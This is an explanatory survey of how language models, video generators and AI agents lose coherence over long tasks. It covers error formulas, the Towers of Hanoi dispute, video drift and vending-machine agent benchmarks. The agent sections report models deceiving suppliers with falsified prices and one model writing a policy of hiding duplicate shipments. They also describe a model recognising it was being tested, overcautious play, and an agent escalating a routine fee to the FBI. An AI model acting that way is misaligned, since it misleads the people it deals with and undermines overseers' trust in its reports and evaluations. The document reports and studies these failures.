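A model can fail at a long repetitive task even if none of its earlier answers was wrong. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, uses attention to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next. When adding two long numbers, it should attend to only two digits and a carry at a time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that it also gives a little weight to many similar, irrelevant tokens, and that it produces a wrong token when these small errors add up past a threshold.

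To turn this into a formula, they assume that the largest error in a run has q independent components, each normally distributed around zero with a spread proportional to the length c. Accuracy is the chance that the combined error stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures the noise, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with a constant step accuracy of 99.54%, chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

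| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

When noise accumulates, a model looks almost perfect on short tasks, but its performance drops quickly as tasks get longer. On very long tasks it does better than p^t predicts, though by then it is hardly useful.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 well in almost every case, while p^t did not. All three models were thinking before they answered, so a cure for self-conditioning does not remove every effect of length. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer, and the formula fitted when they made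 it follow a single method.

A good fit does not prove the mechanism, since other processes could produce a similar curve and the formula has two adjustable parameters. But a remedy based on the theory worked. Labelling each digit with its place made it easier for the model to attend to the right one, and with these labels Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

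The fast deterioration in the table bears on an argument that began in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing length. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

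Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which take 255 moves. As the puzzles neared that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

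In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributed the failures to the test. Long solutions came close to the output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, but models still got zero on them. When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, rather than a list of moves, several models usually wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

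The objection about River Crossing was right, and the revised version of the Apple paper focuses on smaller, solvable cases. The output limit is a weaker explanation. By Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough for a solution with 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50, long before a model would run out of space. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end.

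The evidence from the Towers of Hanoi best fits a failure of execution. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models must know the plan, because they follow it correctly for many moves. Giving the models the algorithm did not help, as one would expect if finding the plan had never been the difficulty, though Shojaee and colleagues treat this result as a sign of weak reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli also gave their models an explicit rule for every move, and accuracy declined along the curve that their noise formula predicts.

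The number of moves does not explain why models fail at the River Crossing puzzle, because a short task can be harder than a long one if it leaves less room for error. With three pairs of people, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made a mistake by the fourth. Yet Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across when the boat held four, which can require 200 correct moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves are safe.

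### Losing the thread of a conversation

Conversations add a different difficulty because users often reveal what they want gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on complete instructions that had been split into pieces and delivered over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. It held up much better when the same pieces arrived in one message, so information lost in the splitting does not fully explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 declined about as much as far smaller models, and extra reasoning did not solve the problem.

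Rewording can still account for part of such a gap. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured the effects of rewording and conversation separately, using 750 questions that require several facts. For some systems, much of the loss appeared once the question was reworded as a set of conversational clues, before any conversation took place.

The pattern over several turns also differs from compounding error. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question and then roughly levelled off, although a Llama model got worse with every turn. *ToolTurns* (2026) found a smaller loss for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Most models lost more at the first follow-up than at the second, where Opus 4.8 partly recovered. This looks more like a one-time loss from depending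 on earlier turns than like compounding error. Some of the loss in *ToolTurns* may come from its automated judge, which had no access to evidence gathered for earlier requests.

### Stories

The method of Sinha and colleagues is hard to apply to a novel. A novel has no single correct next sentence, so step accuracy has no clear meaning. Researchers look for contradictions, abandoned plots and repetition instead. Repetition was an obvious weakness of early models. Xu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again, as described in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026). This resembles self-conditioning, except that the repeated sentence need not be wrong.

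The long novels that Wan and Chen generated contain subtler mistakes, which the experiments on simple tasks help to tell apart. The bishop's wrong name persisted, like Serval's altered count, whereas the character's birth year drifted as the model rewrote its summary. Storing the year as a fixed entry would have prevented that drift, but a fixed entry also makes a wrong name permanent. Serval's reminders worked because they came from a program that had the true count. A story's record usually comes from the model's own text, so it can preserve mistakes as easily as facts.

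*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports that errors or stylistic habits in a model's earlier replies carried over into later ones in creative writing, among other areas. Its examples don't show how much of a book's inconsistency comes from self-conditioning and how much from length. An experiment could test this by planting contradictions in the early chapters of some books, leaving others of the same length without them, and counting new, unrelated contradictions in the later chapters.

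### Very long outputs that hold together

The clearest example of a language model completing a very long task without error also comes from the Towers of Hanoi. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with a system called MAKER. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model.

MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. It never sees the rest of the history, so there are no old mistakes to imitate and no growing context to distract it. The system asks for several answers at each step and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree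 with one another, which is the worst case, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has essentially no chance of finishing the puzzle if it answers only once per step. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as MAKER did, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting at each step.

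The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice some steps were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of sampling. MAKER reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in them. If the most common answer is wrong, taking more votes makes it more likely to win. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained so little from majority voting on the running sum, where all the samples came from the same growing history and could easily share an error.

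Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, and a short list of disks contains all the information needed for the next step. Few tasks have these advantages. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short digital fingerprint and requires keeping track of more information. The model carried the calculation through 196 dependent tool calls, with repeated sampling to make the small operations reliable. Serval notes that the model could still lose track of the round number, which it did not write down.

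Isolating every step also has a drawback, because a model that sees only one step is unlikely to detect a mistake in an earlier one. *LEAD* (2026) therefore has the model look a few steps ahead and combines the overlapping predictions, which leaves enough context to correct errors. It also found that dividing a task into separate steps improved reliability more than just shortening the context.

Voting measures agreement, while a proof checker such as Lean tests whether a step is valid. Suppose a model writes a 10-million-line proof and gets 99.9999% of the lines right. Without a checker, about 10 errors would remain. Lean would reject those lines however convincing the surrounding text was, so the model could correct them before building on them. In the terms of the two-state model, the checker turns silent errors into announced ones. Once the proof passes, people can trust it without knowing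 how reliable the model was or how many attempts failed.

Lean can reject a bad proof step, but a person or a model still has to find a good one, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

Most long text has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A program could flag that a character in a novel is nine in one chapter and eight in another, but to correct the error it would also need to know which age was right.

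## Why do long generated videos drift?

Video models typically generate only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, according to *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). To make a longer video, a system has to generate one short piece after another and fit each to what came before. Long videos drift because errors in earlier pieces carry over into later ones, and the model can use only part of what it has already generated.

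### How a model makes a clip and extends it

A diffusion model makes a clip by starting with random noise and gradually turning it into video. Many current models do this with compressed frames, known as latent frames. During training, the model sees real clips mixed with noise:

x(t) = t · video + (1 − t) · noise

When t is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when t is 1 it is the finished clip. The model learns to predict the direction from one to the other, which is video − noise. To generate a new clip, it starts from noise, predicts the direction and moves a short way along it, then repeats both steps, often 20 to 50 times. It works on every frame at once, so it can adjust any frame to fit any other, which keeps short clips consistent. But the model compares every part of the clip with every other part, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and long clips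 require too much computation.

An autoregressive video model avoids this problem by generating the video in chunks. The model in *BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025), for example, represents five seconds of video, or 81 frames, as 21 latent frames and generates these three at a time, using diffusion within each chunk. Such a model can use finished chunks when it generates later ones, but it cannot change them.

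The simplest systems pass only the last frame or few frames to the next chunk. Others keep a key-value (KV) cache, which Shaulov, Shaar and colleagues (2026) describe in *TokenTrim*. The model divides each chunk into tokens, which here are small patches of the picture. For each token it computes a key, which helps determine when the patch is relevant, and a value, which carries information about the patch. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier chunks. When the model generates a new patch, it compares that patch with the stored keys and draws on the values of the best matches.

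The cache therefore contains only numerical descriptions of patches, with no list of characters or map of the scene. It would soon outgrow the available memory if it kept everything, so most systems keep a sliding window of recent frames. The interactive model Matrix-Game 2.0 keeps nine latent frames by default, dropping the oldest as new ones arrive. A window like this can cause trouble both when clean frames leave it and when damaged ones enter.

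### Damage and forgetting

Chang and colleagues separate two failures that people often call drift. The first is accumulating damage to the image, such as oversaturated colours, excessive contrast or unnatural sharpness, and the second is loss of memory for people, objects and places. Suppose a girl has her back to the camera at the end of one clip and turns around in the next. If the model cannot use any frame that shows her face, it has to invent one. The new face may be perfectly sharp but wrong, while an oversaturated video may still show the right girl.

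An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows that the two failures overlap, since forgetting mainly changed the subject but also damaged the picture. Their full system keeps the caches of up to five relevant earlier clips. Without these caches, the score for subject consistency fell from 0.946 to 0.781, and image quality fell from 0.662 to 0.620. Image quality probably fell because the system could no longer use the earlier clips, which had less damage to pass on.

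Their system also has a method aimed only at image damage. A diffusion model's final clip can be written as a weighted average of its estimates at each denoising step. Chang and colleagues found that the first steps tended to introduce colour errors and the last ones excessive sharpness, so they average only the middle estimates, which were the cleanest.

On three-minute videos, the image quality of a baseline without either method fell from 0.609 in the first half-minute to 0.308 in the last. It dropped by between 0.045 and 0.075 every half-minute, which looks more like steady accumulation than exponential growth. The full system's quality fell only from 0.667 to 0.614, but its largest drop came in the final half-minute, so the test does not show that its quality had stabilised.

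### Why a still scene can collapse

Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *StableWorld* that interactive video models are particularly prone to collapse when the scene is static. They generated long videos of static scenes and measured how much the frames differed. Neighbouring frames were almost identical, but frames 10 or 20 apart differed more, and the scene gradually collapsed.

When the view does not change, each new frame largely repeats the frames in the cache, including their small errors, and the model adds new ones. After a while, the original clean frames have left the window, and the model is copying frames that already contain accumulated errors.

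Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging Matrix-Game 2.0's window from 9 frames to 36 and then 90. This slowed the drift but also slowed generation. They then returned to a 9-frame window and kept the first three frames in it permanently. Later frames stayed close to the first one, which suggests that the larger windows had helped mainly by preserving clean frames.

Videos can drift even when the camera moves. Yang and colleagues give examples in which damage from one view spreads to the next. Their evidence that still scenes are worse is also mostly visual, because a measure of how much frames differ would count ordinary camera movement as error.

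### How researchers measure drift

The Fréchet Video Distance compares a collection of generated videos with a collection of real ones. A neural network turns each video into a list of numbers, and the distance compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two collections:

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower distance means the generated videos are statistically more like real ones. Calculating it separately for successive parts shows how quickly the videos get worse. Ouyang, Teng and colleagues (2026) did this in *DCARL* with 150 driving sequences of 32 seconds.

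| System | 0–8 s | 8–16 s | 16–24 s | 24–32 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 534 | 1,911 | 3,402 | 4,184 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 391 | 685 | 857 | 1,067 |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 582 | 643 | 624 | 602 |
| DCARL | 191 | 256 | 276 | 314 |

Self Forcing's distance grew almost eightfold in half a minute. Stable Virtual Camera hardly drifted, but its first eight seconds were worse than DCARL's last eight. A measure of drift therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of quality.

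VBench, the most common set of tests, scores each video without comparing it to a real one. Its scores for subject and background consistency measure how similar the frames look, and dynamic degree measures whether the video has substantial movement. Imaging quality covers technical faults such as blur and noise, and aesthetic quality estimates how attractive the frames are.

A high consistency score can be misleading, because a collapsed scene may stop moving and so look the same from frame to frame. Yang and colleagues' remedy raised Matrix-Game 2.0's imaging quality from 63.4 to 73.5, but its subject consistency only from 96.5 to 97.0. Another model, Open-Oasis, scored slightly higher on subject consistency without the remedy, although viewers overwhelmingly preferred the videos made with it.

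An average over a whole video can also hide a decline in quality, so Po and colleagues subtract the average quality of all frames from the average quality of the first 20%. This difference understates the full decline. If quality falls in a straight line by D points, the first fifth of the video averages 0.1D below the starting quality and the whole video averages 0.5D below it, so the difference is only 0.4D.

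### Training on the model's own mistakes

Drift is partly explained by exposure bias, the mismatch between training a model to continue clean video and then having it continue its own output. In Self Forcing, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model generates video from its own output during training. The training makes these videos statistically more like those of a teacher model, which can attend to all the frames of a clip at once. Po and colleagues describe the original method as stable for dozens of seconds and its successors, which train on longer generated videos among other changes, as stable for minutes.

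The method can make videos too still. In Po and colleagues' comparison, Self Forcing scored higher than BAgger on frame quality (64.8 against 59.4) but lower on motion (73.9 against 87.6), and its later frames were nearly static. This lack of motion may also be why Self Forcing did so badly on the driving videos, where the scenery has to keep changing. Its teacher was about ten times the size of the BAgger model, which gives Self Forcing an advantage in the frame-quality comparison.

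BAgger, like DAgger, trains a model on situations it reaches itself. No human expert could correctly redraw thousands of damaged frames, so Po and colleagues start with a real frame, let the model continue until the video gets worse, and play the result backwards. The reversed video starts damaged and ends with a clean, real frame, which makes it an example of recovery. They add "in reverse" to the description, train on a mixture of real and reversed videos, and repeat the process with the new model.

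A test on 50-second videos compared BAgger with Diffusion Forcing, which trains a model by adding different amounts of noise to different frames. With Diffusion Forcing, average imaging quality across the video was 7.3 points lower than in the early part. After three rounds of BAgger, the gap was 3.6 points. If the decline was linear, quality fell by about 18 points in total with Diffusion Forcing and 9 with BAgger. After only one round of BAgger, the gap was 11.8 points, because the model overcorrected and its colours became too pale.

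The method assumes that a reversed video is still plausible. That assumption holds for a person walking, but less well for a glass breaking. The method also gives the model no new information about the past, so it can restore the colours of a room without recovering the objects that were in it.

In *Stable Video Infinity*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) train a video model to correct its own errors. They distinguish errors that arise while the model denoises a clip from errors in the frame it starts from. Each clip starts from the last frame of the previous one, so a poor clip makes the next one worse. During training, they estimate the difference between the model's prediction and the real clip and save it. They later add saved differences to clean inputs and train the model to produce the clean clip despite them.

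Training on damaged starting frames mattered most. Subject consistency was 94.7% when training included all the simulated errors, and fell to 73.8% when the starting frames were always clean. Leaving out either of the other kinds of error lowered consistency by about one percentage point or less.

Li and colleagues compared 50-second and 250-second videos of single scenes. Subject consistency fell from 93.1% to 79.4% with FramePack, an earlier method for long video, but only from 98.1% to 97.5% with their own method. The dynamic scores for the longer videos are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests the test used only 14 videos.

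The most stable version also receives a fixed reference image throughout, so error recycling may not explain all of its stability. A version for videos with changing scenes has no such image, and its imaging quality fell from 62.4% to 57.7%. That drop is smaller than the original model's, from 53.1% to 43.4%, but quality still declined, so the result doesn't justify calling the method infinite.

### Keeping clean frames and useful memories

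A fixed anchor frame addresses both failures. It gives the model an undamaged example of the colours and textures, and preserves the people and objects it shows. But Yang and colleagues found that permanently keeping the first frames could stop a model from moving to a new scene. Their method keeps the earliest frame while later ones show a similar view, and discards the more damaged duplicates. When the view changes, it lets the old frames be dropped.

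They tested the method on one-minute videos from Matrix-Game 2.0 and Open-Oasis and 45-second videos from Hunyuan-GameCraft. For Matrix-Game, aesthetic quality rose from 38.8 to 53.4, while speed fell by 1%. The new method received 87.5% of the votes on the temporal consistency of that model's videos. But the method chooses frames only from a short window, so it cannot bring back a room that the user left several minutes ago.

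Anchors can also cause sink collapse, a failure in which the video repeatedly returns to its opening anchor frame. In January 2026, Cui and colleagues presented a remedy called LoL and demonstrated continuous videos of up to 12 hours.

A model that follows its past more closely also preserves more of its mistakes, so a good memory has to be selective. One of Po and colleagues' baselines, History Guidance, strengthens the influence of earlier frames, and its imaging quality dropped by 14.6 points, twice Diffusion Forcing's drop. Weakening that influence by adding some noise to the earlier frames did not help either, and quality dropped by 12.3 points.

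Chang and colleagues select memories by relevance. Their system compares the text description of the current clip with those of earlier clips and keeps the best matches. When several match equally well, it prefers the earliest, which usually has the least damage.

Shaulov and colleagues choose which patches to delete from the cache by how damaged they appear. After generating a new chunk, their system finds the patches that have changed most since the previous chunk. If those changes are more than two standard deviations above the average so far, it deletes those patches from the cache and generates the chunk again. Viewers preferred the results, but a large change is not always a mistake. A door that suddenly opens also changes many patches, and deleting them could erase the model's record of what the door looked like.

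### Filling in between anchors

A system that is given the content of the whole video in advance does not have to generate the frames in order. It can first generate frames spread across the full length, then fill the gaps. Each gap has a fixed frame at both ends, so errors cannot keep growing across the whole video.

DCARL generates widely spaced frames, called anchors, together and then fills in the rest. Using a version of the linear drift model, Ouyang and colleagues argue that error in ordinary generation can grow in proportion to the video's length or faster. With anchors, they argue, the error in any frame is at most a weighted average of the errors in the two nearest anchors, plus a constant. This limit is useful only if the anchors are accurate, and DCARL's distance from real video still rose from 191 to 314.

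Bendel, Bailey and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Goodbye Drift* with Anchored Tree Sampling. Their system generates a few anchors for the whole video, then more anchors between them if needed, and finally the short stretches between neighbouring anchors. It can generate all the stretches at the same level of the tree in parallel.

Bendel and colleagues compared it with ordinary generation on five 30-minute videos, using the same two trained models for both methods. The ordinary versions reset their caches about every 192 seconds, so they used two measures of drift. Chunk drift is the difference in quality between a frame five seconds after one reset and a frame five seconds before the next. The reset jump is the difference in quality across a reset. The table gives the averages for imaging quality.

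| Model and method | Overall quality | Chunk drift | Reset jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive, left to right | 61.8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| LongLive, between anchors | 68.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Reward Forcing, left to right | 63.5 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Reward Forcing, between anchors | 69.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

These are the longest measured results among the methods compared here, but the task was unusually easy. The system transforms an existing video, which supplies outlines, depth, body positions or parts of the picture for every frame. The camera also has to stay still. In a one-minute drone flight, the anchors kept copying the style of the first frame even as the landscape changed.

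The method mostly addresses image damage. If an object appears only between two anchors, nothing ensures that it looks the same next time. Bendel and colleagues saw this in all five videos, for example when hands left the picture and returned looking slightly different. A bad anchor also spoils everything generated from it.

The result illustrates how a long video can have a short horizon. A 30-minute video at 16 frames per second contains 28,800 frames, or about 356 stretches of 81 frames. An ordinary system has to generate these stretches one after another. Anchored Tree Sampling needs only a few levels of dependent steps, and it works from a source video that already determines what happens.

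### Checking and revising

Most remedies so far don't change a piece of video once it is finished. *A2RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a checker between one segment and the next. The system uses Google's Veo 3.1 to generate video, Nano Banana 2 to generate images and Gemini 3 Flash to plan and check the work. It keeps written notes on how each character and place looks and changes, along with reference images and finished segments.

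Each new segment starts from the last frame of the previous one. The system retrieves the relevant notes and images, and sometimes prepares an ending frame in advance. If it generates a new ending frame, it compares that frame with the earlier material and corrects or replaces it if necessary. It then generates the segment and checks it too, making up to six versions before saving one. The notes and images are meant to reduce forgetting, while the checks stop some damage from reaching the next segment. In the two-state model, checking raises the recovery rate.

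Do and colleagues also built a test in which characters, objects and places disappear for at least ten segments and then return, sometimes changed. On 20 five-minute videos, their system scored 0.44 for character consistency, compared with 0.38 for the best baseline. It scored 0.43 on three-minute videos, so consistency showed no sign of declining with length. These videos join many short scenes together, so the system can regularly start again from clean reference images.

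Some of the improvement comes from making more attempts. VideoMemory, a baseline that stores reference images, improved its average consistency on one-minute videos from 0.65 to 0.71 when it could generate as many versions as A2RD and keep the best. A2RD reached 0.78. Seven people rated the one-minute videos, but not the longer ones, and gave A2RD an average of 4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for VideoMemory.

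### Worlds that a user can explore

Interactive world models cannot use several of these remedies. The user's path isn't known in advance, so the models cannot place anchors in the future, and they cannot revise a frame the user has already seen. They depend instead on good training and memory.

When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said that the model's worlds remained largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reached back about one minute. A user might therefore walk around for several minutes without seeing the picture break down, but return to a place they left two minutes ago and find it changed. This fits the changed places that Si and colleagues saw in some Genie 3 runs. Google DeepMind limited sessions to 60 seconds when it opened Genie 3 to subscribers as Project Genie in January 2026, though the limit may reflect cost as well as the model's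 ability.

*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (ABot-World Team, July 2026) presents a model that runs on one high-end desktop graphics card at up to 16 frames per second. To address image degradation and changes in the character's identity, the team trained the model on its own long rollouts, under a teacher model that also handles longer videos, and gave it a stored reference image of the user's character. "Infinite" means that the rollout has no fixed end. The model's cache covers only a limited stretch of recent video, so it does not remember everything the user has seen.

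### How the length of coherent video has grown

Developers have demonstrated such different kinds of video generation that no single number describes the longest coherent video. In October 2022, Google presented Imagen Video, which made short clips, and Phenaki, which extended a video through a series of prompts. OpenAI's Sora made minute-long videos famous in February 2024, and Google DeepMind's Genie 2 followed in December with worlds that a user could explore. Since then, researchers have measured quality over several minutes, while the longest demonstrations have run for hours.

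| Date | System | Length | Kind of video | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Imagen Video | About 5 seconds | Single clip | Demonstration |
| October 2022 | Phenaki | Over 2 minutes | Continuous, with changing prompts | Demonstration |
| February 2024 | Sora | Up to 1 minute | Single or multiple shots | Demonstration |
| December 2024 | Genie 2 | Up to 1 minute, usually 10–20 seconds | Interactive | Developer's statement |
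| August 2025 | Genie 3 | Several minutes | Interactive | Developer's statement |
| October 2025 | Stable Video Infinity | 250 seconds | Single scene | Measured |
| January 2026 | LoL | Up to 12 hours | Continuous | Demonstration |
| May 2026 | A2RD | Up to 10 minutes | Joined segments | Measured |
| 2026 | Anchored Tree Sampling | 30 minutes | Static camera, guided by an existing video | Measured |
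| 2026 | Anchored Tree Sampling | Over 40 minutes | Static camera, guided by an existing video | Demonstration |
| July 2026 | ABot-World-0 | No fixed limit | Interactive | Developers' claim |

The rows do not form a single trend. LoL's 12 hours is 720 times Sora's one minute, reached in less than two years, but a continuous video can run for hours without showing anything that depends on what happened an hour earlier. A2RD's ten minutes may demand more memory than LoL's 12 hours, since its characters have to disappear and come back. The measured results show clear progress on image damage, from seconds to minutes, and to half an hour when an existing video guides the model. It is harder to tell when memory improved, because few of these tests make the camera return to something it has not seen for a long time.

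## How do agents fail on long tasks?

*Vending-Bench*, the simulated vending-machine business from February 2025, produced some of the best-documented failures. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate its machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each job is easy, but most runs used more than 20 million tokens. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and the results varied widely between runs of the same model. The table gives the final value of the business, including cash and unsold stock.

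| Operator | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the human participant, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Even the average is misleading for some models, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had one good run and four that failed within days without a sale. The participant played only once, so nobody knows how much human results would vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they played.

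Agents in *Vending-Bench* and later tests fail in five main ways. An agent can lose track of the state of its task, fail to recover from a reversible mistake, repeat an action that doesn't work, drift away from its goal, or claim to have finished when it hasn't. A single run often involves several of these failures.

### How a late delivery could end a business

Most of the breakdowns that Backlund and Petersson describe began when the agent lost track of the current state of its task. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day, the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, though they often came later in the day. The agent then told its sub-agent, a second model that handled the physical work, to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours and checking again.

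In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to recover from the error. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, and acted as if the simulation would end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the $2 fee. It declared the business closed, noticed that the fee was still leaving its account, and reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead, although it still had $476, nearly all of its starting money.

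The worst o3-mini run is a clear case of repeated error. It began with the same mistake about a delivery. Later, the model wrote that it was moving to the next day but didn't issue the command to do it. When the harness reminded it to use its tools, it wrote almost the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Self-conditioning could explain the loop, since the context was filling up with failed attempts, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this.

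A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and found that the supplier had sent it after Gemini tried to fill the machine. It then restocked and made some sales. In the two-state model, its recovery rate was low but not zero, and it corrected the error by checking outside evidence.

A full context window does not explain these failures. Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation between when the window filled and when sales stopped. They also tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse when it could see more of its history. Five runs of a small model at each size are weak evidence that a longer history does harm, but they don't support the idea that a larger window would have prevented the breakdowns.

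### Agents that last the whole year

The best agents of 2026 no longer break down like this. *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder test, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance after a simulated year. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

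In the new version of the test, the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse. In the original, even the leading models became much less active after about 120 days. Better models may not account for the whole improvement, because the new version also provides better tools for notes and reminders.

Once an agent can keep going for the whole year, its score depends more on other skills, such as finding good suppliers and bargaining with them. Andon Labs, which made both versions of the benchmark, reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

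Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came 12th in November on a test of running a vending machine for a year. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how the model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. An agent can be consistently overcautious, so the low rank is not evidence of incoherence.

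Better coherence has not made the agents more honest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's legal threats in 2025 came from losing track of a delivery. In 2026, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs ruled out simple forgetting by counting a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

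Agents have done much worse when running real businesses, and drift from the goal is one of the problems. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a company's test in which seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, none earned any revenue, and almost all chose to sleep most of the time. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent that is inactive for over half the test is hardly pursuing its goal, although sleeping can be sensible while it waits for a reply.

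Newer models can also get stuck in repetition. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier test in which the model had 24 hours to grow a phone app. It made some useful changes to the code but spent most of the day repeatedly searching for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned nothing.

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested newer models with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. The average loss was $89 for Astra, which sold nothing, $203 for Fable, which made 11 sales, and $256 for Gemini, which made one. Profit over 77 hours is a poor measure of coherence, because an agent that did nothing would have beaten all three models, and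 many businesses started by people would also lose money in their first three days.

### Hours of progress without finishing

Running a business has no set end point, so these tests cannot show whether an agent knows when its work is complete. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests this with 77 tasks from 13 domains. The agents work in a terminal, where they type commands to edit files and run programs. One task is to repair a faulty climate analysis, and another is to reproduce a published experiment. In 30 reconstruction tasks, the agent sees six examples of an existing program's behavior and has to write a program that behaves correctly in those cases and in three hidden ones.

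Each of the 15 models had up to three hours per task. An automatic checker scored the work every 30 minutes on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A score of at least 0.95 counted as a solution. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, or 48%, and got a perfect score on 33 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, and Kimi K3 came third with 17. Across all models, 16.8% of runs succeeded.

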